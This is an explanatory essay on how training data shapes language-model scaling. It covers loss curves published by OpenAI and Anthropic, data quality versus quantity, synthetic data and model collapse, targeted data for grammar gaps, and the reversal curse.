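The patterns in the long-tail derivation can be as small as single facts. Eric Michaud and colleagues at MIT proposed in 2023 that the patterns are often skills. In their quantization model of scaling, a network's knowledge comes in separate pieces called quanta. The network learns the most frequently useful quanta first, and how often each one is useful falls off as a power law. The arithmetic is the same as in the long-tail derivation, but each new quantum can add a general ability.

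Their main demonstration used hundreds of small puzzles. In each one, the network had to determine whether the number of ones in certain positions of a string of zeros and ones was odd or even. It received the string and a label identifying the puzzle, and some puzzles came up far more often than others. The network learned each puzzle fairly suddenly, starting with the most common puzzles, and could then solve it for strings it had never seen. The average loss across all the puzzles still fell smoothly because the sudden drops happened at different times. They also sorted the predictions of real language models into groups that seemed to depend on the same skill. One group involved continuing a numbered sequence, a small rule that works for any list.

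The long-tail explanation is compatible with both memorization and learning general rules. With the Caesar cipher, for example, one model might learn each of the 25 possible shifts as a separate pattern, while another learns a single pattern that covers all 25. Both could have smooth loss curves, but the first would still fail at any shift it hasn't seen, while the second would no longer have that limitation. Telling them apart requires testing whether each model has learned the rule, because the cipher makes up far too little of the corpus to affect the shape of the curve.

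The quantization model still only partly supports the view that more data will remove limitations. It implies that more data removes them one skill at a time, starting with the skills most often needed to predict the training text. A skill that matters a great deal in research but rarely helps predict a web page would be learned very late. If a skill never helps predict the training text, nothing in training would lead a language model to learn it.

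### Equal loss, different behavior

Two models with the same loss can be good at different things. Suppose that 1% of the tokens in a test are mathematics and the rest are ordinary text. One model has a loss of 2.000 on the ordinary text and 1.50 on the mathematics. Another has about 1.995 on the ordinary text and 2.00 on the mathematics, so both average 1.995. The first model gives the correct mathematical tokens about 65% more probability, but the second model's advantage of about 0.005 on ordinary text offsets this because ordinary text makes up 99% of the test.

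*Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* argues that getting better at predicting general web text helped early models with nearly everything, but helps less with harder abilities as models grow. A model learns forum styles, celebrity gossip and news well before it learns advanced mathematics, which makes up very little of the web. Difficult text can still have a low loss. Good models often predict difficult mathematics better than a stranger's blog, because the blog has unpredictable names, digressions and word choices.

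Two models can also have the same loss on every kind of text in the test and still differ on other text. Suppose the addition problems in a corpus never have numbers longer than three digits. One model stores all the answers, and another learns to add column by column and carry. Both make the same predictions throughout the corpus, so no test drawn from it, however large, could distinguish them. But only the second model can add four-digit numbers. The training objective depends only on the predictions, so it doesn't determine which method a model learns.

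Developers may still have some reason to expect the more general solution. Storing every answer for three-digit addition takes a million entries, while storing the method of carrying takes very little space. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* suggests, more speculatively, that large corpora favor general solutions for a similar reason. They may describe the same concept hundreds of times in slightly different words, and learning the common structure then takes fewer parameters than memorizing each version. Language models also have less opportunity to memorize because they usually make fewer than four passes over their data, whereas researchers used to train image classifiers on the same small dataset for about 100 passes. This argument is plausible for concepts that the corpus describes in many ways, but much weaker for a concept that appears on three pages, all copied from one source.

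### Can uncovered meaning put a floor under error?

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization* that errors can persist however much data is added. They study reinforcement learning that scores only the final answer. They divide what a model could use into a "causal" feature (the reasoning a question requires) and a shortcut (a surface clue that happens to go with the right answer in training).

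For example, suppose that the longest option is always correct in a set of multiple-choice questions. A model that always picks the longest option gets full marks in training. They then group all possible questions by the reasoning they require and define semantic coverage, η, as the share of this space where the shortcut still works. If the model's average loss on the rest is at least δ, its overall loss is at least:

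(1 − η) × δ

The number of training examples doesn't appear in this expression. Suppose picking the longest option works for 90% of the questions that users ask and gives the wrong answer at least half the time on the other 10%. A model that always picks the longest option will then be wrong at least 5% of the time, whether it trained on a thousand questions or a billion.

The result depends on three strong assumptions about shortcuts. The first is that the real reasoning doesn't help predict the training reward once you know what the shortcut predicts. The second is that the shortcut is much easier to learn. The third is that training then leads the model to rely on the shortcut alone, which is based on an assumed preference for simple solutions. Given all three, the bound amounts to little more than the claim that a model will make mistakes wherever its only method fails. The hard part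 is showing that a real model relies only on the shortcut.

The first assumption can easily fail in a large and varied corpus. If the longest option is wrong in even 1% of the training questions, training rewards real reasoning on questions where the shortcut fails, and the exact theorem no longer applies. A model might still learn the shortcut instead if the exceptions were rare enough and the reasoning hard enough. The theorem doesn't establish how many exceptions are needed to prevent this, so that has to be tested empirically.

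Chen and colleagues also make the opposite assumption from Zou and colleagues about what more data adds. Chen and colleagues assume the added examples are of the same narrow kind, so coverage stays fixed as the sample grows. Zou and colleagues draw examples from an endless tail of patterns, so a larger sample always includes some that the smaller one missed. Adding a million algebra problems from the same template fits the first assumption, while adding a trillion tokens from a varied web crawl is closer to the second. Chen and colleagues' bound is therefore a good warning about narrow training sets, but weak evidence that pretraining on broad text must leave the same errors in place.

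Even they don't consider the floor permanent. They propose adding examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, or scoring the intermediate steps as well as the final answer. Pretraining arguably already does a little of both, since a worked solution in a textbook requires the model to predict every step.

### Does better data change the constant or the exponent?

Changing the constant *B* multiplies the data term by the same factor at every amount of data. The effect of changing the exponent *b* grows with the amount of data, because *b* determines how much more data it takes to halve the term again. If cleaning the data only lowered *B*, developers would get a one-time gain, but each further halving would still require multiplying the data by the same factor as before.

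In the long-tail model, developers can also change which patterns are rare. If α is 1.5 and curation moves a mathematical skill from rank 1,000,000 to rank 10,000, the skill becomes 1,000 times more common in the data, and a language model can learn it from a thousandth as many tokens. The language model would look much more capable without being any better at learning. Zou and colleagues suggest going further and pruning the data to make the tail lighter, which should raise the exponent.

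In *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026) studied scaling on real text, using 23 datasets they made from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They made fourteen by filtering, such as removing duplicates or offensive pages. The other nine included text that a language model had rewritten as clearer prose, questions and answers, or textbook chapters. They trained more than 2,000 models with 100 million to 8 billion parameters and fitted a separate scaling law for each dataset.

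Better data changed both the constant and the exponent, often in ways that partly canceled out. For example, removing exact duplicates from one filtered dataset lowered *B* from 442 to 157 but also lowered *b* from 0.171 to 0.156. The lower constant alone would cut the data term by nearly two-thirds. But with the lower exponent, each further halving of the term requires about 85 times as much data instead of 58. At one trillion tokens, the data term is still much smaller with the duplicates removed, about 2.1 compared with 3.9.

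Some of this trade-off may come from how the curves are fitted. A steeper curve needs a higher constant to pass through the same points, so errors in one value tend to produce matching errors in the other. Kricheli and colleagues cite another study in which constants and exponents moved together for this reason. The finding that the curves for different datasets cross is more trustworthy than the individual values. A dataset that gives the lowest loss for small models may not do so for larger ones, so small experiments can lead a developer to choose the wrong dataset.

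The results also fit poorly with the simplest version of the long-tail explanation, under which rewriting text with a language model should cut off some of the tail and therefore raise the exponent. In one comparison, the data exponent was 0.321 for natural text and 0.291 for text rewritten entirely as questions and answers. Mixtures of the two had higher exponents than either, at about 0.34. Ardalani and colleagues say that neither the long-tail theory nor the theory based on dimensions consistently predicts the effects of their changes to the data. The long tail remains a good explanation of how smooth progress could arise from coverage alone, but it doesn't yet predict how a particular change to a real corpus will alter the curve.

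## How much of recent progress came from training data, and can the data keep growing?

Until November 2026, the leading AI companies kept secret how well their models predict text. OpenAI then published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5, and Anthropic published its own curve twelve days later. For nearly three years, OpenAI's models became much more capable while their loss hardly changed, so much of their progress then must have come from something other than better prediction of text.

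### What OpenAI and Anthropic published

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks most AI techniques just make use of the intelligence that comes from training a model to predict a very large corpus. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes loss as a measure companies could use to agree on common safety limits. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99, compared with about 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for OpenAI's recent models.

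These differences are larger than they look. A model with a loss of 0.99 typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 37%, compared with 40% at a loss of 0.91 and 45% at 0.80. These probabilities multiply across tokens, so a model with a loss of 0.80 gives a correct 100-token piece of code about 60,000 times as much probability as a model with a loss of 0.91.

OpenAI tested 13 models on a fixed set of code that it had taken from its own codebase and held out of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham analyzed the results for METR, an organization that measures AI capabilities, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after the trend changed in February 2026. The second rate is about seven times the first, but METR's estimates range from four to ten times depending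 on the method used to fit the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

The earlier rate of 0.022 a year is an average over one large drop and a long plateau. At that rate, loss would fall by about 0.08 between mid-2022 and early 2026, roughly the drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that little then changed from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and that steady improvement resumed with GPT-5.3.

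Some abilities can be matched to these loss levels after the fact. The original ChatGPT, at 0.99, could write a passable school essay, and GPT-4, at 0.91, passed a simulated bar exam. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, infers from the labels on OpenAI's chart that GPT-6.2 Astra, or an internal model with the same pretraining, produced one of the company's major mathematical results. But nobody could have predicted these abilities from the curve. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that no one on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

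Anthropic's loss curve runs from Claude 1, released in 2023, to unreleased models. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes three of them, from August, September and November 2026. The November model had a much lower loss than its predecessors and a clearly higher capability score than Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model. Anthropic and OpenAI measure loss on different data, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable. Techkoll reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026. METR finds this less clear than for OpenAI, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat.

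### What the curves can't show

OpenAI's test set is small, as the company admits, and contains only code. Adding more code to the training mix will lower the loss on such a test even if the model gets no better at anything else. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, raised this objection and suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artifact of the measurement. Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found that loss tracked capability about equally well across 19 models whether it was measured on code, web text or a miscellaneous mixture. This weakens Ord's objection but doesn't rule it out, because none of the 19 models came from OpenAI.

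The plateau after GPT-4 may also hide some real improvement if OpenAI didn't correct for a change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. The tokenizer introduced with GPT-4o has a larger vocabulary and tends to produce fewer tokens, which raises the loss per token even when a model predicts the text equally well. For example, if the negative logarithms of two models' probabilities each add up to 90 on the same piece of code, the loss is 0.90 for the model that cuts the code into 100 tokens and 1.00 for the one that cuts it into 90.

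The curves don't separate the effect of data from the effects of larger models and better training methods, which is their most serious gap for anyone interested in data. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would at least show how much of the fall came from using more compute.

The curve can also stay flat while a developer adds data. According to Epoch AI's version of the formula, a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens has the same loss as one with 35 billion parameters and about 3.6 trillion tokens. A company that wanted cheaper models could therefore halve their size and use 2.6 times as much data, and the chart would show no improvement. OpenAI may have done something like this with GPT-5. Epoch AI believes the company concentrated on post-training a smaller model because it was under time pressure and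 doing the same with a large one would have been difficult.

### Why did OpenAI's loss fall faster in 2026?

The explanation gw favors is that OpenAI was catching up. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years, and one of its founders, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Once OpenAI had fixed its pretraining, it could apply all the accumulated improvements together and use computing power that had since become available. A gap of five or six months between that model and GPT-6.2 would leave enough time for another large training run, which outsiders usually estimate takes three to four months.

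Another possibility is that AI systems have begun to speed up the research that improves pretraining. Pachocki expects more of this and, according to Lorica (2026) in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, thinks AI could contribute to a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027. But if AI assistance were the main reason for the 2026 break, we would expect a similar break at Anthropic, which also uses AI heavily in its research. Anthropic's weaker acceleration fits better with a problem particular to OpenAI, though both explanations can be partly right.

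Neither explanation requires a sudden increase in data, and the progress need not have come from sheer computing power either. 机器之心 quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, as saying that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations each to train, many of them far less. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, so a model trained on 30 trillion tokens within this budget can use up to about 560 billion parameters on each token. Such a model would be large but not gigantic, so better methods and better data probably account for much of Anthropic's progress. McCandlish's figure doesn't show how much each contributed.

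It is also unclear how the faster fall in loss affected users. Techkoll reports that neither Epoch AI's capability index nor METR's own shows a matching break in trend. In a December 5 research note, three METR researchers hypothesize that models also differ in how well they use a longer output. A model that writes out more reasoning can score higher even if its loss stays the same, and the researchers suggest that the balance between lower loss and better use of output may have changed over time at OpenAI.

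### Similar loss, very different abilities

Comparing models with nearly the same loss gives a rough idea of how much progress came from outside pretraining. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures that Anthropic used, with scores from the company's own version of Epoch AI's capability index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
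| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

Reinforcement learning taught o1 and o3, but not GPT-4o, to reason at length before answering. They scored 15.5 and 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that on the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics exam for American high-school students, GPT-4o solved an average of 12% of the problems and o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each. o1 overcame most of GPT-4o's weakness without getting noticeably better at predicting text, even though GPT-4o's failures could reasonably have suggested that it needed training on more mathematics.

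Pretraining still matters. GPT-4.5 wasn't trained in reasoning, yet it scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o, and its loss was 0.028 lower. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, concludes that loss gives something like a lower bound on what a model can do, but not an upper bound. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but notes that it doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) adds another Anthropic objection, that a developer can shift the loss by changing how it organizes training or formats the test.

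Ivanov estimated how much models gained from improvements outside pretraining. He studied 19 open-weight reasoning models with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. He measured each base model's loss on text written after all the models had been trained, corrected for differences between tokenizers, and fitted a formula that predicts the capability score from the loss and the release date. At equal loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about half of the progress (52%, with an uncertainty range of 35% to 75%) would have happened without any improvement in loss.

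The other half went along with lower loss, and data is only one of the things that lower loss. So Ivanov's result is closer to an upper limit on how much pretraining data contributed than an estimate of it. The result covers only open models over 18 months, and he is unsure how far it applies to the leading companies.

The timing of the gains also fits the explanation that they came from reasoning. The blogger nostalgebraist notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's capability trend became about twice as steep in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models arrived, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. He suggests that large-scale reinforcement learning reached Anthropic later. Epoch AI is more cautious about the cause because several changes came within a few months of each other, including heavier reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and more computing power for each answer.

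Many weaknesses of the 2023 models therefore shrank for reasons other than additional pretraining data. That doesn't prove the models became better at unfamiliar tasks, because reinforcement learning can also widen the range of tasks a model has trained on. If a model practices on a hundred thousand competition problems, a new competition problem will often resemble one of them. Epoch AI found a hint of this in WeirdML V2, a test of unusual machine-learning tasks in which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Progress on this test didn't accelerate when reasoning models arrived, although it did on Epoch AI's other measures. One possible reason is that developers hadn't focused their reinforcement learning on this kind of task. Another is that the test leaves little room for the trial and error that reasoning models are good at.

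### Data against model design

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han (2026) ran a small-scale experiment to separate the effects of better data from those of better models. They collected one public recipe for building a model and one public corpus for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, a fully open model, and included changes in architecture, training algorithms and settings. The corpora started with OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025 they included UltraFineWeb, which uses a trained classifier to pick the most useful pages from scrapes of the whole web.

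They then trained models on combinations of recipes and corpora from different years. The training corpora differed, so they couldn't compare the models by loss. Instead, they compared average scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions.

Between 2019 and 2025, better data cut the computing power needed to reach a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better models cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two kinds of improvement hardly depended on each other. Adding their separate effects explained 88% of the variation in scores, so together they would cut the computing power needed by a factor of about 44. Data accounts for about two-thirds of that gain, counted in doublings of efficiency.

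This is the most direct evidence that data drove pretraining progress, but it concerns the quality of the data much more than the quantity. The largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, ten million times less than the Anthropic figure. At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with roughly 290 million parameters on about 6 billion tokens. Even the 2019 corpus was larger than that, so a model of this size could not have used much of the extra text in the newer corpora. They must have produced better results mainly because their text was better.

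Patel and Han expect the advantage to shrink in large models. A small model has little room, and junk takes up space it needs for useful material, while a large one can absorb a lot of mediocre text and still learn what is useful. They also warn against concluding that work on models mattered little. Much of that work made larger training runs possible by preventing them from becoming unstable or running out of memory, and an experiment with a fixed small budget doesn't measure that benefit.

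The 12-fold gain also depends on the choice of tests. A filter that favors clear, factual, educational pages will select text similar to the material that multiple-choice exams draw on, so some of the gain probably comes from wider coverage of that kind of question. An experiment with the same design could check this by adding tasks that don't resemble any of the corpora, but models this small would fail most of them whatever data they were trained on.

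### How much human text is left?

Forecasts that developers would run out of text predate most of the models in this section. In *Will we run out of data?* (2022), Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI predicted that developers would exhaust the stock of high-quality text before 2026. A year later, Patel's essay *Will scaling work?*, written as a debate between a Believer and a Skeptic, began with the shortage of data. Patel expected powerful AI by 2040 or much sooner if scaling could continue, and much later if it couldn't.

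Villalobos and colleagues revised their forecast in 2024, after researchers had found that carefully filtered web pages could do as well as hand-picked sources such as books, and that models could usefully train on the same text several times. They now estimated the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. If training sets kept growing at the same rate, developers would use all of it between 2026 and 2032.

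The corpus Microsoft AI used for MAI-Thinking-1 has 30 trillion tokens, about a tenth of the central estimate for all public human-written text. Under the scaling law, with a data exponent between 0.28 and 0.37, ten times as much text divides the data term by only 1.9 to 2.3. If the estimate is right, using everything people have written in public would halve the data term about once more. Halving it again would take several times more text than exists.

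Training data is also getting harder to access. In *Consent in Crisis* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues examined the websites behind C4, a widely used public corpus. Within about a year, new restrictions on crawlers had closed off around 5% of all C4's tokens and more than 28% of the tokens from its most important, actively maintained sources. These sources matter more than their size suggests because new facts tend to appear there first.

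### Reading the same text again

A developer short of text can let the model read the same text more than once. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained about 400 models for *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) to find out what this is worth. They fitted a formula in which each further pass over the data is worth less than the last. If a corpus has *U* different tokens and the model reads it *n* times, the result is about as good as reading this many new tokens once:

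*U* × [1 + 15.4 × (1 − *e*^(−(*n*−1)/15.4))]

For a corpus of one trillion tokens, the formula gives:

| Passes over the corpus | Tokens read | Worth in new tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 trillion | 1 trillion |
| 4 | 4 trillion | 3.7 trillion |
| 16 | 16 trillion | 10.6 trillion |
| 40 | 40 trillion | 15.2 trillion |

Training on the same text four times is almost as good as training on four times as much text. After about 40 passes, more repetition adds very little, and no number of passes helps more than about 16 trillion new tokens would. This also limits how strictly developers can filter their data. Patel and Han point out that very strict filtering leaves so little text that a large model has to be trained on it dozens of times, which works worse than fewer passes over a larger corpus of more average quality.

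Repeating training data can help a model learn facts that the corpus mentions too few times, but not facts that it never mentions. If a model needs ten examples to learn a fact and the corpus mentions it three times, four passes may be enough. Average loss doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of gap. It depends mostly on common patterns, so repetition can lower it as new text would, even though the same facts and patterns are still missing from the corpus.

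### Text written by models

Synthetic data, which a model or a program produces, could in principle remove the shortage. Whether it adds anything depends on where the new information comes from.

Rewriting is the simplest method. A model restates an existing page in other words, which adds no facts but gives the model being trained several versions to learn from. The Chinese company Moonshot AI tested this for its model Kimi K2 (2025). A model trained on ten passes over the original text answered 23.8% of the questions correctly on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. A model trained on one pass over each of ten rewritings answered 28.9%. The facts were the same in both cases, so the varied wording helped the model learn or retrieve them.

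Rewritten text works best as a supplement to natural text. Ardalani and colleagues found higher data exponents for mixtures of the two, which is consistent with an earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025). In that study, when the data budget was large, a mixture of one-third rewritten and two-thirds natural text reached a given loss five to ten times faster than natural text alone. Training on rewritten text alone was no faster than on natural text.

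Synthetic data can also contain things that no person has written. A short program can produce any number of multiplication problems with correct answers. A language model can write a million programs and keep the ones that pass their tests, or attempt a million proofs and keep the ones that a proof checker accepts. The tests and the proof checker add information because they separate right attempts from wrong ones, which the model couldn't reliably do by itself. Patel and Han didn't test how well synthetic data extends a corpus, though they note that AI companies obviously use it widely. They consider this question crucial, since curation can improve a fixed body of text only so far.

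### When does training on model output do harm?

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it generate a new training set, trained the next model on that set, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval church architecture with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors. The models degraded much less when each generation's training set included 10% of the original text.

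When models learn from text written by earlier models, rare material disappears first. If one document in 100,000 mentions a certain fact, and a model that reproduces the frequencies in its training data perfectly writes 100,000 documents for its successor, the fact should appear once on average. But there is a 37% chance that it won't appear at all, in which case no later model can learn it. After five generations, the chance that the fact has disappeared is about 73%, while a fact that starts in one document in a hundred is almost certain to survive. The average quality of the text can look fine at first, even as it covers fewer rare facts.

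The fifth model has lost the fact only because each new training set replaced the previous one. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared replacing the old data with adding to it. They proved a result for linear regression, the fitting of a straight-line relationship to noisy data. If each generation's data replaces the last, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations. If all the earlier data stays in the training set, the new noise from generation *i* counts for only 1/*i*² as much:

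1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

So the error never exceeds 1.64 times its original value, no matter how many generations follow. Small language models trained on children's stories also got worse when the researchers replaced the data and held steady when they added to it.

Developers are in the second situation, since they still have the web pages and books that people wrote before 2022. As long as they keep using them, the jackrabbit kind of collapse is unlikely. Text about later events poses a slower problem, because both people and models write it and developers can't always tell which is which. If a model invents a detail about a new law and a hundred websites repeat it, the next model's training data will contain a hundred apparent sources for it. No program can check a generated account of what a town council decided last spring the way a proof checker can check a proof, so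 getting more data about facts of that kind still depends on people finding them out.

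## When does added data teach a rule, and when only more cases?

Developers can also add data aimed at one weakness, which takes far less text than enlarging the whole corpus. Small experiments of this kind show the effect of data most clearly, because researchers can keep the model and training method fixed and change only the training data. The added data usually improves performance on similar cases. If it has taught the model a rule, performance should also improve on cases quite unlike the ones added.

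### Adding missing grammar

In *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models*, Renduchintala and Bhatia (2026) tested their model on BLiMP, which covers 67 patterns in English grammar. Each question is a pair of sentences, and the model passes if it gives the grammatical one a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. For example, "Only the students who Maria taught have ever complained" is grammatical, but "The students who only Maria taught have ever complained" is not. Their model scored 21% on this pattern, so it usually gave the ungrammatical sentence the higher probability.

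The model had 124 million parameters and was trained on 20 passes through 100 million tokens of web text. It scored below 50% on nine patterns. For each of these, the researchers trained a new model on the same amount of text, but replaced 1% of it with documents that a larger language model wrote to include the pattern. Only about 3,000 sentences in that 1% contained the pattern. For a control model, the replacement 1% was synthetic text that didn't target any pattern.

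| Pattern | Web text only | Control | Targeted examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Only … ever" | 20.9% | 17.0% | 69.4% |
| "There" with "all" or "every" | 23.4% | 12.6% | 51.8% |
| "What" or "that" in long sentences | 23.8% | 24.6% | 41.2% |
| "Ever" in questions | 30.8% | 25.2% | 44.2% |
| "It's herself that Karen blamed" | 37.2% | 44.7% | 78.9% |
| Questions about part of a subject clause | 40.4% | 31.3% | 52.2% |
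| "You bought which car?" | 45.3% | 44.6% | 63.2% |
| Questions about sentences joined by "and" | 46.5% | 40.7% | 62.4% |
| "The woman who fired Bill hurt herself" | 49.0% | 50.4% | 46.0% |

Eight of the nine scores rose, but only four ended well above 50%. Two rose from below 50% to about 50%, meaning the model picked the right sentence about as often as the wrong one. Two others were still below 50%.

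Sometimes very little text was needed. About 30 sentences like "It's herself that Karen blamed" raised the small model's score on that pattern to 72.3%. Meta's Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, scored 49.6%. With a hundred times as much ordinary web text, the small model scored 36.2%, though its score on "only … ever" rose from 20.9% to 57.8%. Adding ordinary text can therefore improve a model on one pattern but leave a gap on another that a page of well-chosen sentences would mostly close.

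The test sentences were new, so the model had learned more than a list of sentences, but what it learned may still be quite shallow. "It's herself that Karen blamed" is right and "It's herself that blamed Karen" is wrong, so a model can pass by learning that a name or noun comes after "that". A general rule about words like "herself" should also have helped with "The woman who fired Bill hurt herself", but the score on that pattern rose only from 49.0% to 49.9%.

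Renduchintala and Bhatia report that targeting one pattern often improves related ones, but their full results support this only weakly. Examples of the difficult "only … ever" pattern raised the score on an easier test from 55.1% to 98.4%. The easier test checks whether a sentence with "ever" has "only" in it at all. Examples of "You bought which car?", which have nothing to do with "ever", raised the same score to 97.1%, so the first gain may not reflect a shared rule. The researchers give one score per condition, so chance differences between training runs could account for much of this apparent transfer.

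### What captions leave out

Some information is rare in training data because people don't bother to write it down. Someone who posts a photo from a stadium will probably write "at the game today!" without counting the people in it. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) estimated how often captions include such details in LAION, a collection of about two billion captioned images from the web. Only about 0.1% of the captions correctly stated where one thing was in relation to another, and 1.7% stated a number of objects.

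Kamath and colleagues then tested 32 versions of OpenCLIP, a model that matches images to captions, trained on between 80 million and two billion captioned images. One test asked whether an object was on, under, left of or right of another, so guessing would score 25%. The five model sizes they list scored between 26% and 31%, and neither larger models nor more data helped. Counting improved with scale, from 43% for the smallest model to about 60% for the larger ones, but so slowly that they expect reaching human performance to take several orders of magnitude more computing power.

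More captions from the same source don't change the proportion that mention positions. But a low proportion can't be the whole explanation, because 0.1% of two billion is two million captions, and the grammar model needed only 30 sentences for its best-known success. The training objective may also contribute, as other researchers have suggested. OpenCLIP learns by picking the right caption for an image from a batch. It can usually do this by recognizing the objects, so training does little to teach it which one is on the left.

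Kamath and colleagues directly tested the effect of better captions only for counting. They further trained LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about images, on 26,000 examples, 39% of which involved counting. Its counting score rose from 49.8% to 54.4%. The same amount of its usual training data raised the score to 50.7%, so the extra counting examples added 3.7 points, or about 19 of the 507 test images. The gain is real but small, and it came from a short round of training. The result doesn't show whether learning to count helped with anything else.

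For positions, the evidence comes from comparing models that differ in many ways. Two versions of Molmo, an open model whose developers asked people to describe object positions when captioning images, scored 76% and 88%, while two versions of LLaVA-1.5 scored 38% and 62%. But the researchers estimate that Molmo's training text states positions less often than LLaVA's (2.2% compared with 4.7%), which weakens the evidence that the captions helped. Molmo also learned from the coordinates of objects in images, which may explain its lead.

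At least some of these weaknesses do go away. GPT-4o scored 91.5% on positions, but only 22.2% on captions containing "not", where guessing would give 25%. Nobody outside OpenAI can say which data helped it with positions, but whatever it learned didn't carry over to negation. Similarly, when Kamath and colleagues asked caption writers to mention counts and positions, the writers did so but still rarely mentioned what was absent from the picture. Asking them to mention absences too raised the share of captions with a negation to 52%.

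### The reversal curse

A person who learns that Alice's husband is Bob also knows that Bob's wife is Alice. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found that language models do not generalize this way. They trained GPT-3 further on facts about invented people, such as "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne", with 30 different wordings of each. Asked for the composer, GPT-3 gave the right name 96.7% of the time. When questions reversed the order used in training, accuracy was close to zero, and the right name was no more probable than a random one. The effect was weaker for facts about real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time.

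The models could easily reverse a fact given in the prompt, so they had the logical ability, but they didn't apply it to what they had learned in training. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) argued in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that even the whole internet wouldn't solve the problem, because most facts are rare and many appear in only one order. They proposed also training on reversed copies of the text, which helped a great deal but supplied the missing direction one fact at a time.

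Training a model on many facts in both orders may not teach it that facts are reversible. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested this with 1,000 invented entities and 20 relations between them. The training data gave 99% of the facts (19,800) in both directions and the other 200 in only one. Ordinary next-token models stored all the training facts but scored near 0% on the 200 missing reversals, so they had not learned the rule.

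Models that learned by filling in blanks scored about 100% on reversed facts. But their training had included the reverse direction, because filling in the first name in "Alice's husband is Bob" requires predicting Alice from Bob. When Coda-Forno and colleagues stopped blanking out the first name, accuracy fell to zero. The successful models seemed to store a fact and its reverse separately, though the analysis could only detect simple, linear connections between them.

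In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) added sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" to the training data, which contain no information about anybody's spouse. A model with one billion parameters then got 50% of reversals right, compared with almost none before. The researchers also proved that these sentences are enough for a very simple network to learn reversal, provided that it already represents "husband" and "wife" as exact opposites. Thousands of reversed facts had failed to teach other models to reverse new ones, so this is good evidence that the form of the data can matter more than the number of cases.

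In larger models, the problem is now mostly recall. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 could complete 95% to 98% of the facts when given the preceding text. Without reasoning first, they still couldn't reliably answer questions about 25% to 33% of the facts, and reversed questions were harder than direct ones. But the reversed questions were no harder in multiple-choice form.

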